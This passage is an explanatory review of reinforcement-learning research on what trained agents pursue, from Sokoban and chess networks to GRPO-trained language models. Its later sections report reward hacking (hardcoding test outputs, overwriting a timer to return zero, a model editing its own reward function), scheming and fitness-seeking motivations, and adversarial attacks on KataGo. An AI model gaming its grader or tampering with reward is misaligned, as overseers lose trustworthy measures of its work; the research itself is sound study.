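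The weights in the second stage encode the effect of a push, such as a box moving one square to the right when pushed right. They are part of a world model that the network learned without being trained to predict the next board. After Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied these weights by 1.4, an agent trained only on 10 × 10 boards solved a 40 × 40 level. They found the same kind of mechanism in four other trained networks. Their results also revise the 2024 conclusion about search, because the network can hold two competing routes at once and select one.

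The network usually takes the shorter route because that route is the first to connect a box to a target. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The network doesn't choose by adding up rewards, because the numbers in the path channels don't reflect a route's length, even though each step reduces the reward by 0.1 and a longer route should therefore have a lower value. A separate output does estimate future reward, and it served as the baseline during training. The network probably calculates this estimate by counting the squares on its planned routes, in which case the estimate depends on the plan and doesn't guide it.

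Taufeeque and colleagues call the agent a mesa-optimiser, a term that Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. The agent's goal seems to be getting boxes onto targets. In examples from Bush and colleagues, it changed its plan when walls appeared or disappeared during a level, as one would expect if it were pursuing an outcome. But if targets stopped earning reward, the trained network would probably go on planning routes to them, because seeing a target prompts it to plan a route. It would then fail a revaluation test even though it plans before every move.

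### Must a capable agent contain a world model?

Sokoban suits DRC unusually well because the layout of the network's memory matches the board. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in a different type of network, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Other researchers have found signs of look-ahead in chess networks and language models, but the chess networks learned from the results of search and the language models from human text.

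Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, approached the question mathematically. They proved that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, whatever its design or training. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
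- The agent sees the whole state and has at least two possible actions.
- It receives a goal as an input, and always acts the same way given the same goal and history.
- A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The proof shows how to recover the model by giving the agent either-or goals and watching which option it pursues. Suppose pushing a stiff door opens it with some unknown probability. An experimenter tells the agent to push the door 100 times and make it open either at most 60 times or more than 60 times. The agent's first action commits it to one of these options. The experimenter then repeats the test with other thresholds. If a competent agent switches from "more than" to "at most" when the threshold reaches about 70, the door must open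 on roughly 70% of pushes.

If P is the true probability that an action leads to a particular next state, and P̂ is the estimate recovered from the agent's choices, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.25 for an agent that can handle sequences of 10 sub-goals, 0.075 for 100 and 0.024 for 1,000. An agent that succeeds at longer tasks must therefore have a more accurate model.

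Richens and colleagues tested a version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, so it didn't meet the theorem's last condition, but the average error still fell as the agent learned to achieve longer goals.

The theorem doesn't apply to a short-sighted agent whose goals must all be met immediately after its first action. Richens and colleagues proved that even an optimal agent of this kind need not reveal the value of any of the probabilities. Its choices can show that one action is more likely to work than another, but not how likely either is.

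A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that act partly at random or see only part of the state, and requires competence at fewer goals. But if every state looks the same to the agent, the best behaviour under the original set of goals doesn't depend on the true probabilities, so nobody could recover them from that behaviour.

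As Richens and colleagues point out, the theorem shows that a model is encoded in the agent's policy, but not that the agent uses it to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would also satisfy the theorem. The theorem also doesn't apply to DRC, which learned to solve one kind of puzzle and receives no goal as an input. The theorem does show that a sufficiently general agent will have knowledge of consequences even if its training isn't model-based. But the environment in the theorem has no rewards, and the experimenter supplies the goals, so the result doesn't show whether such an agent would predict reward or pursue it.

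### The coin and the end of the level

In Sokoban, DRC's apparent goal matched the task. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed that a model-free agent can also learn a goal that differs from the task. The agent trained with PPO on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gave a reward of 10 and was always at the right end of the level.

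When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find them anywhere.

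The agent's policy and value function had also learned different things. The value function gave high values to states near the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. A policy that pursued high values should have stopped at the wall, but when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. It seems to have learned just to move right, which is closer to repeating a rewarded action than to pursuing an outcome. The researchers say their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

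In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests and received reward only for opening chests. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. The agent collected keys as if they were valuable in themselves rather than only as a means to open chests.

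### Redirecting an agent that looks for cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the inside of another network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with PPO, this one to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When Mini and colleagues put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner.

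Predictions of whether the network would go to the cheese, based on three distances, were 82.4% accurate, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The network was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after accounting for the length of the path. An agent that planned by counting steps wouldn't be affected by straight-line distance, so the network seems to respond partly to how close the cheese looks.

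About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the cheese's location. Researchers replaced the activations in these channels with ones from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, the network's preferred move at the junction where the paths to the cheese and the corner split changed in 40% of cases. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in only 11%.

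Mini and colleagues then raised one of the 32,768 activations in that part of the network, at the position corresponding to a square they had chosen. The agent often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This was less effective for squares far from the path to the top-right corner. Even changing all 11 channels had less influence than moving the real cheese, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

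These results are better evidence than the coin experiment that an agent is pursuing an outcome, because they show that the network represents the cheese's location and that this representation helps determine where the agent goes. DRC compares possible routes, but these results don't show that this network does.

Neither experiment shows an agent pursuing reward. After Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, it still gave a reward of 10, but the agent ran past it. The agent also ran past the place its value function rated highest. This is evidence against the idea that the agent was seeking reward but expected to find it at the end of the level, where its value function predicted it. In the maze, the altered activation sent the agent towards squares with neither cheese nor reward. But both agents saw only the game screen, which contained nothing like a reward button, so the experiments can't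 show what either would have done if it had known about its reward signal and been able to control it.

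## What does a policy trained to imitate tree search come to value?

The agents that ran past the coin and looked for cheese had learned from the rewards that followed their own actions. AlphaZero's policy network learns from a tree search instead. The search compares the moves available in a position, and training makes the network more likely to choose the moves the search favored. Researchers call this distillation and the resulting network a distilled policy. Because the search picks moves for their predicted outcomes, the network might acquire the search's goal. It might also acquire simpler preferences that usually lead to the same moves, or learn to look ahead for itself.

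### How the search trains the network

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called this method expert iteration. They tested it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The "expert" is a tree search and the "apprentice" is a neural network. Each round has three steps:

1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
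2. The expert searches each position, using the apprentice's policy to decide which moves to examine most.
3. The apprentice trains to match the expert's choices, and then guides the next round of searches.

DeepMind independently developed the same method for the Go program AlphaGo Zero. In that program and in AlphaZero, the search also chooses the moves in the training games.

The network learns to match the share of simulations in which the search chose each move:

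loss = −Σ [N(s, a) / N(s)] ln π(a | s)

N(s, a) is the number of simulations that chose move a in position s, N(s) is the total, and π(a | s) is the network's probability for the move. The loss is lowest when π(a | s) equals N(s, a)/N(s), the move's share of the simulations. Anthony and colleagues also trained a network on only the move the search picked. It predicted that move about as well as the network trained on shares did, but the network trained on shares was about 50 Elo points stronger, enough to win roughly 57% of games between them. Two moves of similar strength get similar numbers of simulations, so the shares show how much each choice matters.

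Suppose a position offers three moves, and the search runs 100 simulations. The slope of the loss for each move's preference score is the network's probability minus the search's share, and training changes the score in the opposite direction. With a learning rate of 0.1, one update has this effect:

| Move | Network's probability | Share of simulations | Direction of update | Probability afterwards |
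|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80% | +0.30 | 51.1% |
| B | 30% | 15% | −0.15 | 29.3% |
| C | 20% | 5% | −0.15 | 19.6% |

If the program then plays A and loses the game, REINFORCE with a baseline would make A less likely. The update in the table stays the same, because the policy's loss function includes neither the move played nor the result. The result trains the value function, which influences later searches, so reward affects the policy's targets only through the search. The policy and value function usually share most of their layers, however, so the result also affects the features that the policy uses.

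Distillation could also train the cleaning robot to press its reward button before it had ever done so. If the robot's model predicted more reward for the button than for the trash can, most simulations in the search would include pressing the button, and the policy would be trained to press it too. But the model would have to predict the results of untried actions better than MuZero's does.

### A search that stays close to the network's habits

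The search's choices also depend on the policy it is meant to improve. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that the shares of simulations in AlphaZero's search approximate the solution to a simpler problem. Among all possible sets of probabilities y for the moves, find the one that maximises

Σ q(a) y(a) − λ KL(π, y)

The first term is the average value of the moves, where q(a) is the search's estimate for move a. The second is a penalty for departing from the network's policy π. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The weight on the penalty is

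λ = c√N / (M + N)

where N is the number of simulations, M is the number of legal moves and c is the constant from the search formula. The penalty gets weaker as N grows, roughly in proportion to 1/√N.

In the example above, the 80/15/5 split is about what this formula gives if c is 1.25 and the search's value estimates for the moves are 0.60, 0.43 and 0.19. With 10,000 simulations and the same values, the split would be about 97/2/1. If the estimates for all three moves were equal, the search would return the network's own 50/30/20 split and the network would learn nothing. With three moves, 100 simulations and fixed values, the search's shares are within two percentage points of the formula's exact solution.

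Model-free methods such as TRPO, the forerunner of PPO, also improve a policy while penalising large changes to it. AlphaZero's policy therefore learns in much the same way as a model-free one, except that its estimates of each move's value come from search. This makes distillation by itself less likely to produce a different kind of motivation. How the search assigns value, and which moves it explores, should matter more.

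If the search never tries a move because the network considers it unlikely, the training target has no new information about that move. AlphaGo Zero reduces this problem by adding random noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search. Grill and colleagues replaced the simulation counts with the exact solution to their formula. Their version worked better than the original method on Atari games and simulated robots, and was much less sensitive to the number of simulations.

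### A copied preference can outlast its reason

In the maze example, the policy network copies the search's preferences but not the reasons for them. Suppose the MuZero agent's policy network learned to give turning left a probability of 85% from searches the agent ran when the cheese was worth 1.0. Its training targets were pairs of percentages, which recorded how strongly the search preferred left but not that the cheese was the reason.

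The cheese is now worthless, and the agent's model predicts a reward of 0 for it. A search of 50 simulations goes right 39 times, as before. But without the search, the agent goes left on 85% of trips, much like the model-free agent. It then fails the revaluation test, even though its preference came from comparing outcomes.

The preference changes when the agent searches again and the network copies the result. If the network matches the new counts exactly, its probability of turning left falls to 22%. A second search that starts from this policy goes right 48 times out of 50, and copying those counts lowers it to 4%. The agent doesn't need to make another trip if it can repeat the search on old recordings of the junction. But if it never searches from the junction again, the old preference can remain indefinitely.

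### How well the copy plays alone

A distilled policy can play very well without search. In Hex, Anthony and colleagues' best network trained to imitate a plain tree search won 87 of 162 games against that search, which used 10,000 simulations per move. The search combined with the network won 97% of its games against the plain version.

In many other tasks, search seems to help mainly during training. Hamrick and colleagues found that their agents kept most of MuZero's performance when they acted without search. They also tested separately two ways search could help during training. A variant that barely used planning reached 46.7% of full MuZero's score. Using a full search only to produce the policy's targets raised this to 68.5%, and using it only to choose actions, which gave the agent better experience to learn from, raised it to 66.7%. Doing both raised it to 90.3%.

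When Hamrick and colleagues let trained agents search with up to 625 simulations per action, the median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than with the usual number, perhaps because errors in the learned model accumulated. Replacing the learned model with a perfect simulator improved the median by only about two points.

They also tried breadth-first search, which examines every action in turn without using the policy network. Performance fell sharply, even with the perfect simulator. With five simulations in Sokoban, this search tries each of the five actions once and chooses the one that leads to the highest-valued state. This did much worse than following the policy alone. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the value function is unreliable for actions the policy rarely takes. The policy had therefore learned to avoid some bad actions that the value function still rated highly, so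 the agent's learned values aren't enough to predict what the policy will do.

### Does the network learn to look ahead?

A network trained to imitate tree search could play chess well by remembering which moves suit which kinds of position, or by working out some consequences itself. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of the second in Leela Chess Zero, a chess program based on AlphaZero's design. They used only its policy network, which has a rating of over 2,600 on the chess site Lichess without any search. The network was trained on the results of searches by an earlier version of Leela, so it is a distilled policy.

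Jenner and colleagues chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. Each puzzle has one winning first move, the opponent replies, and the original player then makes the third move. The network stores a list of activations for each square. The researchers replaced the activations for one square with those from a slightly altered position, then measured how much less likely the network became to choose the winning first move.

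The square where the third move would land was unusually important. Changing it reduced the odds of the correct first move enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Changing the most influential of the squares unrelated to the first move, the third move or the alteration would, on average, lower it only to 37%. Jenner and colleagues also found a part of the network that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting a single number in it to zero greatly reduced the odds of the correct move in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe of the network identified the third move 92% of the time, compared with 15% for an untrained network.

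These results show that the network uses information about a future move to choose its current one. However, Jenner and colleagues chose difficult positions that the network could solve, and they studied only one line of play in each. They didn't test whether the network compares several lines.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) looked for such comparisons in 609 positions where the network gave about half its probability to each of two moves. Changing the activations for the square of one line's third move often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line, which suggests that the network weighs both. Cruz also found weak signs of information about the seventh move, counting both players' moves. He says he can't tell from his experiments whether the network is planning or using sophisticated pattern matching.

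The search that trained the network ran explicit simulations and counted them. As in the Sokoban agents, training produced a different way of looking ahead that serves a similar purpose.

### When the network finds the right move and plays another

A network can look ahead correctly without acting on the result. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out the move the same Leela network would choose after each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final output favoured another.

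The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and the network usually replaced the winning move with a quiet one. Its look-ahead still seemed to work. The third-move square again had a large effect, and a probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, the network's value output gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the policy's move.

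Sandmann and colleagues then ran the search that normally produces Leela's training targets. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its simulations to the correct move, so the training objective would have favoured that move had these positions come up in training, though they probably didn't. The final layers seem to have learned a preference for safe play. This preference would be sensible in ordinary games, but it sometimes overrides a winning sacrifice.

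To test this, Sandmann and colleagues altered the network's activations so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so part of the improvement may come from making the network more aggressive in puzzles where aggression usually wins. In the general set of 10,000 puzzles, the change solved 519 more but caused 129 new failures. They haven't worked out how the network implements its preference for safety, and they ran the causal tests on only one network.

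Leela finds the forgotten moves with enough search, but it needs more simulations than it would if the search used the policy from the second-to-last layer. This agrees with Grill and colleagues' formula, in which the search starts close to the network's preferences and relies less on them as it runs longer.

### Positions that more search does not fix

Search doesn't always correct the network so easily. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs to find weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo trains its policy to imitate its own search. It plays about as well as a top-100 European player without search, and much better than the best human players when it runs 4,096 simulations per move.

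The first attack got KataGo's policy to pass while behind on points. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game, and the attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. KataGo had trained under the scoring rules that made these games losses. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained a second attacker, which gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. Amateur players can beat the attackers, so they don't win by being good at Go.

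KataGo's developer later added examples of such attacks to its training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) found that new versions of the ring attack still worked:

| KataGo version | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Protected against early passing | No search | 100% |
| Protected against early passing | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| Without that protection | 10 million | 72% |
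| Retrained, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Retrained, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The last two rows involve newly trained attackers, so the table doesn't measure the effect of search alone. Still, both studies found that search helped but didn't solve the problem. The attacker won most games even when KataGo ran 10 million simulations per move, about 2,400 times as many as it needs to be clearly superhuman. KataGo's search uses the network to suggest moves and to judge the positions it reaches, so a mistake about rings can affect both.

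KataGo may have lost these games only because it misjudged whether the ring was safe. But in most forgotten puzzles, Leela's value output already favoured the correct move, so misjudging the position can't fully explain the policy's choice.

### Distilling search into language models

For a language model, each branch of the tree might be a possible next step in a proof or action on a website. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) describes two main uses of Monte Carlo tree search. One is to improve an answer as the model produces it, without changing the model. The other is to generate training data for the model, which is close to expert iteration.

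Search can make credit assignment more precise. Suppose a model has written half a solution to a mathematics problem and is considering two next steps, A and B. It completes the solution ten times from each, and reaches the correct answer eight times from A and twice from B. A learner can then strengthen A because it worked better than B from the same point, whereas basic REINFORCE would strengthen every step of a successful solution. *OPTS-TTPO* (2026), which adds tree search to policy-gradient learning, cites several other recent methods that combine trees with reinforcement learning for language models, including TreeRL and TreePO.

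In chess, the rules determine who won, but a language model's search may have to rely on a less dependable score. The survey reports that searches for autonomous agents typically combine task success with costs and extra rewards for progress, so a model trained on their results would copy choices that scored well on this combination. If a checker accepts some incorrect proofs, a search guided by it can find more of them, and distillation can then make the model more likely to write such proofs without search. The model could learn which kinds of argument pass without having any representation of the checker.

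Sandmann and colleagues compare Leela's training with that of reasoning models, which learn from chains of reasoning that led to correct answers. They leave open whether a language model might also work out a correct solution to a math problem and then override it with a learned preference.

### What the distilled policy pursues

Gwern's description of AlphaZero's network as a cache of the search fits positions like those in its training games. A true cache would also return the search's answer on the forgotten puzzles, but the network doesn't. Its preference for safe moves is a learned proxy for what the search usually chooses. The look-ahead experiments add evidence that the network also selects some moves for what they lead to. The chess results therefore best fit a mixture of look-ahead and learned preferences, in which the preferences sometimes override the look-ahead.

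When the network does look ahead, its training fixes the outcome it pursues. Suppose the rules of chess changed so that a checkmated player won. A search that had the new rules would avoid giving checkmate whenever it searched deep enough to reach the end of the game. The policy network receives only the board as input, so without further training it would keep trying to give checkmate. Cruz suggests testing these networks on chess with slightly different rules. Such a test could show how far their look-ahead generalises, but it couldn't distinguish a desire to win from a desire for reward, because the network has no information about either the new rules or the reward signal.

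## What does outcome-based training strengthen in a language model that already knows about reward?

Unlike Leela's policy network, a language model has usually been trained on text about reinforcement learning, unit tests and exam marking before developers train it with rewards. They then give it problems, check its answers with a grader such as a set of tests or a learned scorer, and reward each answer as a whole. This could strengthen the skills that solve the problems, habits that happened to accompany success, or reasoning about what the grader will accept.

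### How GRPO assigns credit

Many developers use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a descendant of PPO that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). PPO usually trains a value function alongside the policy to supply a baseline. For a language model, this means running a second large network, which is hard to train when the only reward comes at the end of an answer. GRPO does without it by comparing several answers to the same question:

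1. The model writes a group of answers. DeepSeek used 64 for each question.
2. The grader gives each answer a reward.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Every token in the answer (a word or part of a word) receives that advantage. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely.

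Like PPO, GRPO limits how much one update can change a token's probability. The standard version also penalises the model for moving far from a reference copy of itself.

In the simplest case, which *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. Suppose a model writes eight answers and two are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Other results give other advantages:

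| Right answers out of eight | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | No update | No update |

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. Some versions of GRPO skip this step, but they learn less from a rare success on a hard question.

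The model's reasoning is part of its output, so it gets the same credit as the final answer. Suppose four of the eight answers include the thought "the tests probably check only small inputs". If the thought appears in one right answer and three wrong ones, the advantages cancel out (1.73 − 3 × 0.58 ≈ 0). If it appears in both right answers and two wrong ones, they add up to +2.31. These sums ignore answer length, which also affects the update. In the second case, the thought gains credit because answers containing it were right more often than average, whether or not the thought made them right.

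*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version in which a grader scores each reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. This makes credit more precise, but a remark about the grader could still gain credit from good steps after it.

GRPO is model-free because it assigns credit using only answers the model wrote, and no part of it predicts what a different token would have led to.

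### The dispute over whether language models are model-based

In a 2023 note, Turner limited his argument about reward to model-free policy gradient methods. GRPO is one of these methods, so by his classification the argument covers language models trained with it. Gwern disagrees, calling a model like Claude model-based because its training text records the behaviour of people, who plan. He thinks such a model optimises reward "if it's smart and knowledgeable enough to do so", and that this is why language models exploit flaws in their graders.

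Turner's label describes how training assigns credit, while Gwern's describes what the network can do when it acts. Both can be correct, as with the Sokoban agents, which learned from policy gradients and still plan their moves. If a language model can predict what its grader will reward and choose its answer accordingly, training can strengthen this tendency from the first update. In the cleaning robot example, this would be like having the reward feature, R, available from the start. Developers would then need to protect their graders more carefully, because a model that looks for ways to score well will find flaws that a model focused on the task might miss.

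However, Gwern's conclusion needs a further step. A model that has learned to imitate planners may be able to plan, but people plan for many different things, and few plan to increase a reward signal in their own heads. One commenter told Gwern that, as a human, they would not leave their family to spend the rest of their life in an "experience machine" that supplied pleasant experiences.

Another commenter accepted the label "model-free" but argued that it matters less than Turner suggests. A model-free system can pursue a goal if it generalises well from similar cases and its input contains the goal, as a language model's prompt often does. The commenter also thought the value function used in training might develop a general representation of whatever brings reward. GRPO has no value function, so any such representation would have to form in the policy itself.

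### What Turner withdrew and what he kept

Turner returned to the subject in *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* (2025). By then, language models often earned reward in ways their developers hadn't intended, such as by writing the expected output of each test into a program instead of solving the problem. Many readers took this behavior, called reward hacking, as evidence against his 2022 essay.

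Turner replied that the term covers two things. One is specification gaming, in which a model finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well. The other is reward optimisation, in which a model tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting its reward function. He thinks nearly all observed cases are specification gaming, and that his essay was only about reward optimisation. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude modified its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

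However, Turner withdrew one of his original arguments. He had reasoned that reward-seeking would have to start early in training to become an agent's main goal, and that an agent wouldn't know about reward that early, but language models do. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, for this reason and two others. A model may have learned from its training text that clever AIs always try to get reward, and may behave that way once it thinks of itself as a clever AI. He also thinks it would be easy to deliberately make a model prioritise reward, perhaps just by telling it to.

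He still predicts that reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimiser spontaneously. He would accept that he was wrong if a credible published result showed a trained system that met three conditions:

- When it has a clear choice between more reward without the task and the task without more reward, it chooses reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks.
- This behaviour came from standard reinforcement learning. Nobody told the system to maximise reward or trained it on examples of doing so.
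- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by altering stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

A second, stricter prediction also requires evidence that the behaviour didn't come from stories in the training text about misbehaving AIs. Researchers could get this evidence by reproducing the result in a model that had never read about AI.

The third condition excludes many reward-seeking models. Suppose a model writes whatever it believes the tests will accept, and would abandon the user's real aim to do so, but never interferes with the tests. It is reward-seeking in the sense that its beliefs about reward determine its behaviour, but it wouldn't count against Turner's prediction. One commenter on his follow-up thinks current models are close to this, and that OpenAI's o3 wants to "solve the task", in a sense closer to the reward than to what people intended,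 but probably wouldn't short-circuit its reward if it could.

The boundary between the two kinds of reward hacking can also be unclear. Another commenter mentioned a model that was asked to make a program faster and instead overwrote the timer to always return zero. A reply classed the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, which would make this specification gaming. But the model also interfered with the measurement that determined its reward, as the cleaning robot would by tampering with its monitor.

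Reading a model's reasoning isn't enough to tell whether it wants reward. Turner notes that "to get higher reward, I should do X" might be a loose way of talking about doing well, or a phrase copied from text about AI. It might also describe a step towards some other goal, or express a desire for reward itself.

### A thought has to occur and succeed

A model that knows about reward can think about it during training, but GRPO can strengthen that thought only when an answer contains it. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in a game where they controlled everything the model had learned beforehand.

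In the game, a player must get past obstacles such as a locked chest. The familiar tool, a key, normally works 80% of the time. In a few games the rules have changed, so the key never works and the player needs another tool, such as a hammer. If this happens in 5% of games, a player whose key has failed twice should switch tools. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on 9 million recorded games, then trained them further with GRPO.

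With GRPO, the models learned to switch at the right moment when the recorded games included enough timely switches. But none of 90 runs learned to switch after two failures when players had done so in at most 1 of 232 decisions. GRPO instead reduced the small probability that the models had given the switch by between a quarter and a half, because the key kept earning rewards in ordinary games.

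The best predictor of whether a run learned the switch was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. When that number was about 35, a run had an even chance of learning it. In the 1-in-232 case, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch with four to eight times as much training.

We can apply the same count to a thought about the grader. If the thought occurs in one answer in a thousand and 70% of those answers succeed, about one group of eight in 179 will include a successful answer containing the thought. A model would need roughly 6,300 questions to produce 35 such groups. This is only an illustration, because the threshold of 35 is specific to the game and the training settings. The game also differs because switching was the only way to win after the rules changed, whereas a language model can often succeed without thinking about its grader. Still, the calculation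 suggests that a rare thought could become more common over a long training run.

The results also suggest that a strengthened thought may spread beyond the situations in which it was rewarded. The game had nine test rules, each linking an obstacle to its usual tool. Across all 210 runs, including the 90 in which the switch was rarest, the model learned to switch for none of the rules in 138 runs, for all nine in 53, and for only some in 19. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. GRPO apparently strengthened a general skill of trying the other tool after a failure. The models had at most 85 million parameters and the rules all had the same structure, so it is unclear whether thoughts about graders would spread as easily between, say, coding and mathematics.

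### Why several motivations fit training equally well

Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioural selection model, published in December 2025, is a general way to predict what training strengthens. They treat a motivation as a cognitive pattern, meaning a computation inside the language model that influences its actions. In their causal graph, a pattern leads to actions, the actions lead to reward, and reward gives the pattern more influence over the deployed model. They predict that the surviving patterns will be those whose actions do most to bring about that influence.

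*Fitness-Seekers*, from Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where both work, names the three kinds of motivation in their coding-agent example. A fitness-seeker wants to be selected, or wants something that leads directly to selection, such as reward. A schemer earns reward to get something that selection makes possible, such as long-term power. A kludge is a collection of narrower aims that together earn as much reward.

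All three fit training equally well, but Redwood Research gives a reason to expect a fitness-seeker rather than a schemer. A schemer has to work out that reward serves its long-term goal. If training never requires this extra reasoning, the reasoning may weaken, leaving a model that wants reward for its own sake.

Fitness-seekers can also differ in what they want. One might want reward for the whole episode, and another only the return that follows its current action. Standard GRPO gives one reward at the end, so the two would behave identically. A third might want to influence the deployed model, and would give up reward if getting it made developers less likely to deploy the model. GRPO could also favour a model that wants to do better than the rest of its group. In the example with two right answers out of eight, if one right answer could somehow make the other fail, its advantage would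 rise from 1.73 to 2.65.

The model's starting tendencies can decide between motivations that earn the same reward. The research group Geodesic explains why in *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*. In its simplest model, training changes the preference score for each strategy at a rate of

probability of the strategy × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose a model tries to help the user in 20% of its attempts, tries to score well in 10%, and uses an ineffective strategy in the remaining 70%. The first two strategies always earn 1 and the ineffective one always earns 0, so the average reward is 0.3. The score for helping rises at 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, and the score for trying to score well rises at 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. Following the rule until only 1% of attempts fail gives this result:

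| Strategy | Start | When 1% of attempts fail |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to help | 20% | 92% |
| Trying to score well | 10% | 7% |
| Ineffective | 70% | 1% |

Reversing the first two starting shares would reverse the final ones, and the rewards would be the same throughout. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves that in this kind of model the ratio between two equally good strategies always moves further in favour of the one that started ahead. Real training uses a limited sample of answers, so luck in the first few updates can also decide which strategy ends up ahead.

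Barzdukas and colleagues also built a language model to show how training can select between policies the model already has. They taught it to answer multiple-choice questions as either "Alice" or "Bob", with about equal probability. Alice answers correctly when a question is labelled A but refuses when the same question is labelled B. Bob does the opposite. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A, without rewarding either name. After this training, the model answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on questions labelled B.

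The model was still able to answer the questions labelled B, since they were the same questions. Training had selected a policy that happened to refuse them. The two policies were artificial, and unlike the helpful and score-seeking strategies above, they earned different rewards in training. But the experiment supports the idea that reinforcement learning can change which existing policy a model expresses, with effects that only appear outside the training tasks.

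A favourable start offers less protection when the grader makes mistakes. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest attempts earn an average reward of 0.8 because some tasks are too hard, while cheating always earns 1. If cheating is rare at first, the model learns to make honest attempts, but it switches to cheating with enough further training. This agrees with Christiano's argument that training will eventually favour whatever earns the most reward, although how long it takes depends on where the model starts.

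### A toy model of reward-seeking

A language model trained on many kinds of task might learn a separate way of succeeding at each one, or a general habit of working out what the grader rewards. *Physics of RL* (2026) uses a small mathematical model to study when training favours the general habit. It counts an attempt as reward-seeking if the language model reasons about wanting reward, for any purpose, and acts on that reasoning. This definition is much broader than Turner's category of reward optimisers, because it includes models that might never try to tamper with anything.

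In each environment, or type of task,

expected reward = p × S + (1 − p) × L

Here p is the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, S is the average reward of such attempts (the reward-seeking skill), and L is the average reward of all other attempts (the local skill). Training can raise all three. Each is a logistic function of an adjustable score, and training changes each score in proportion to its effect on expected reward.

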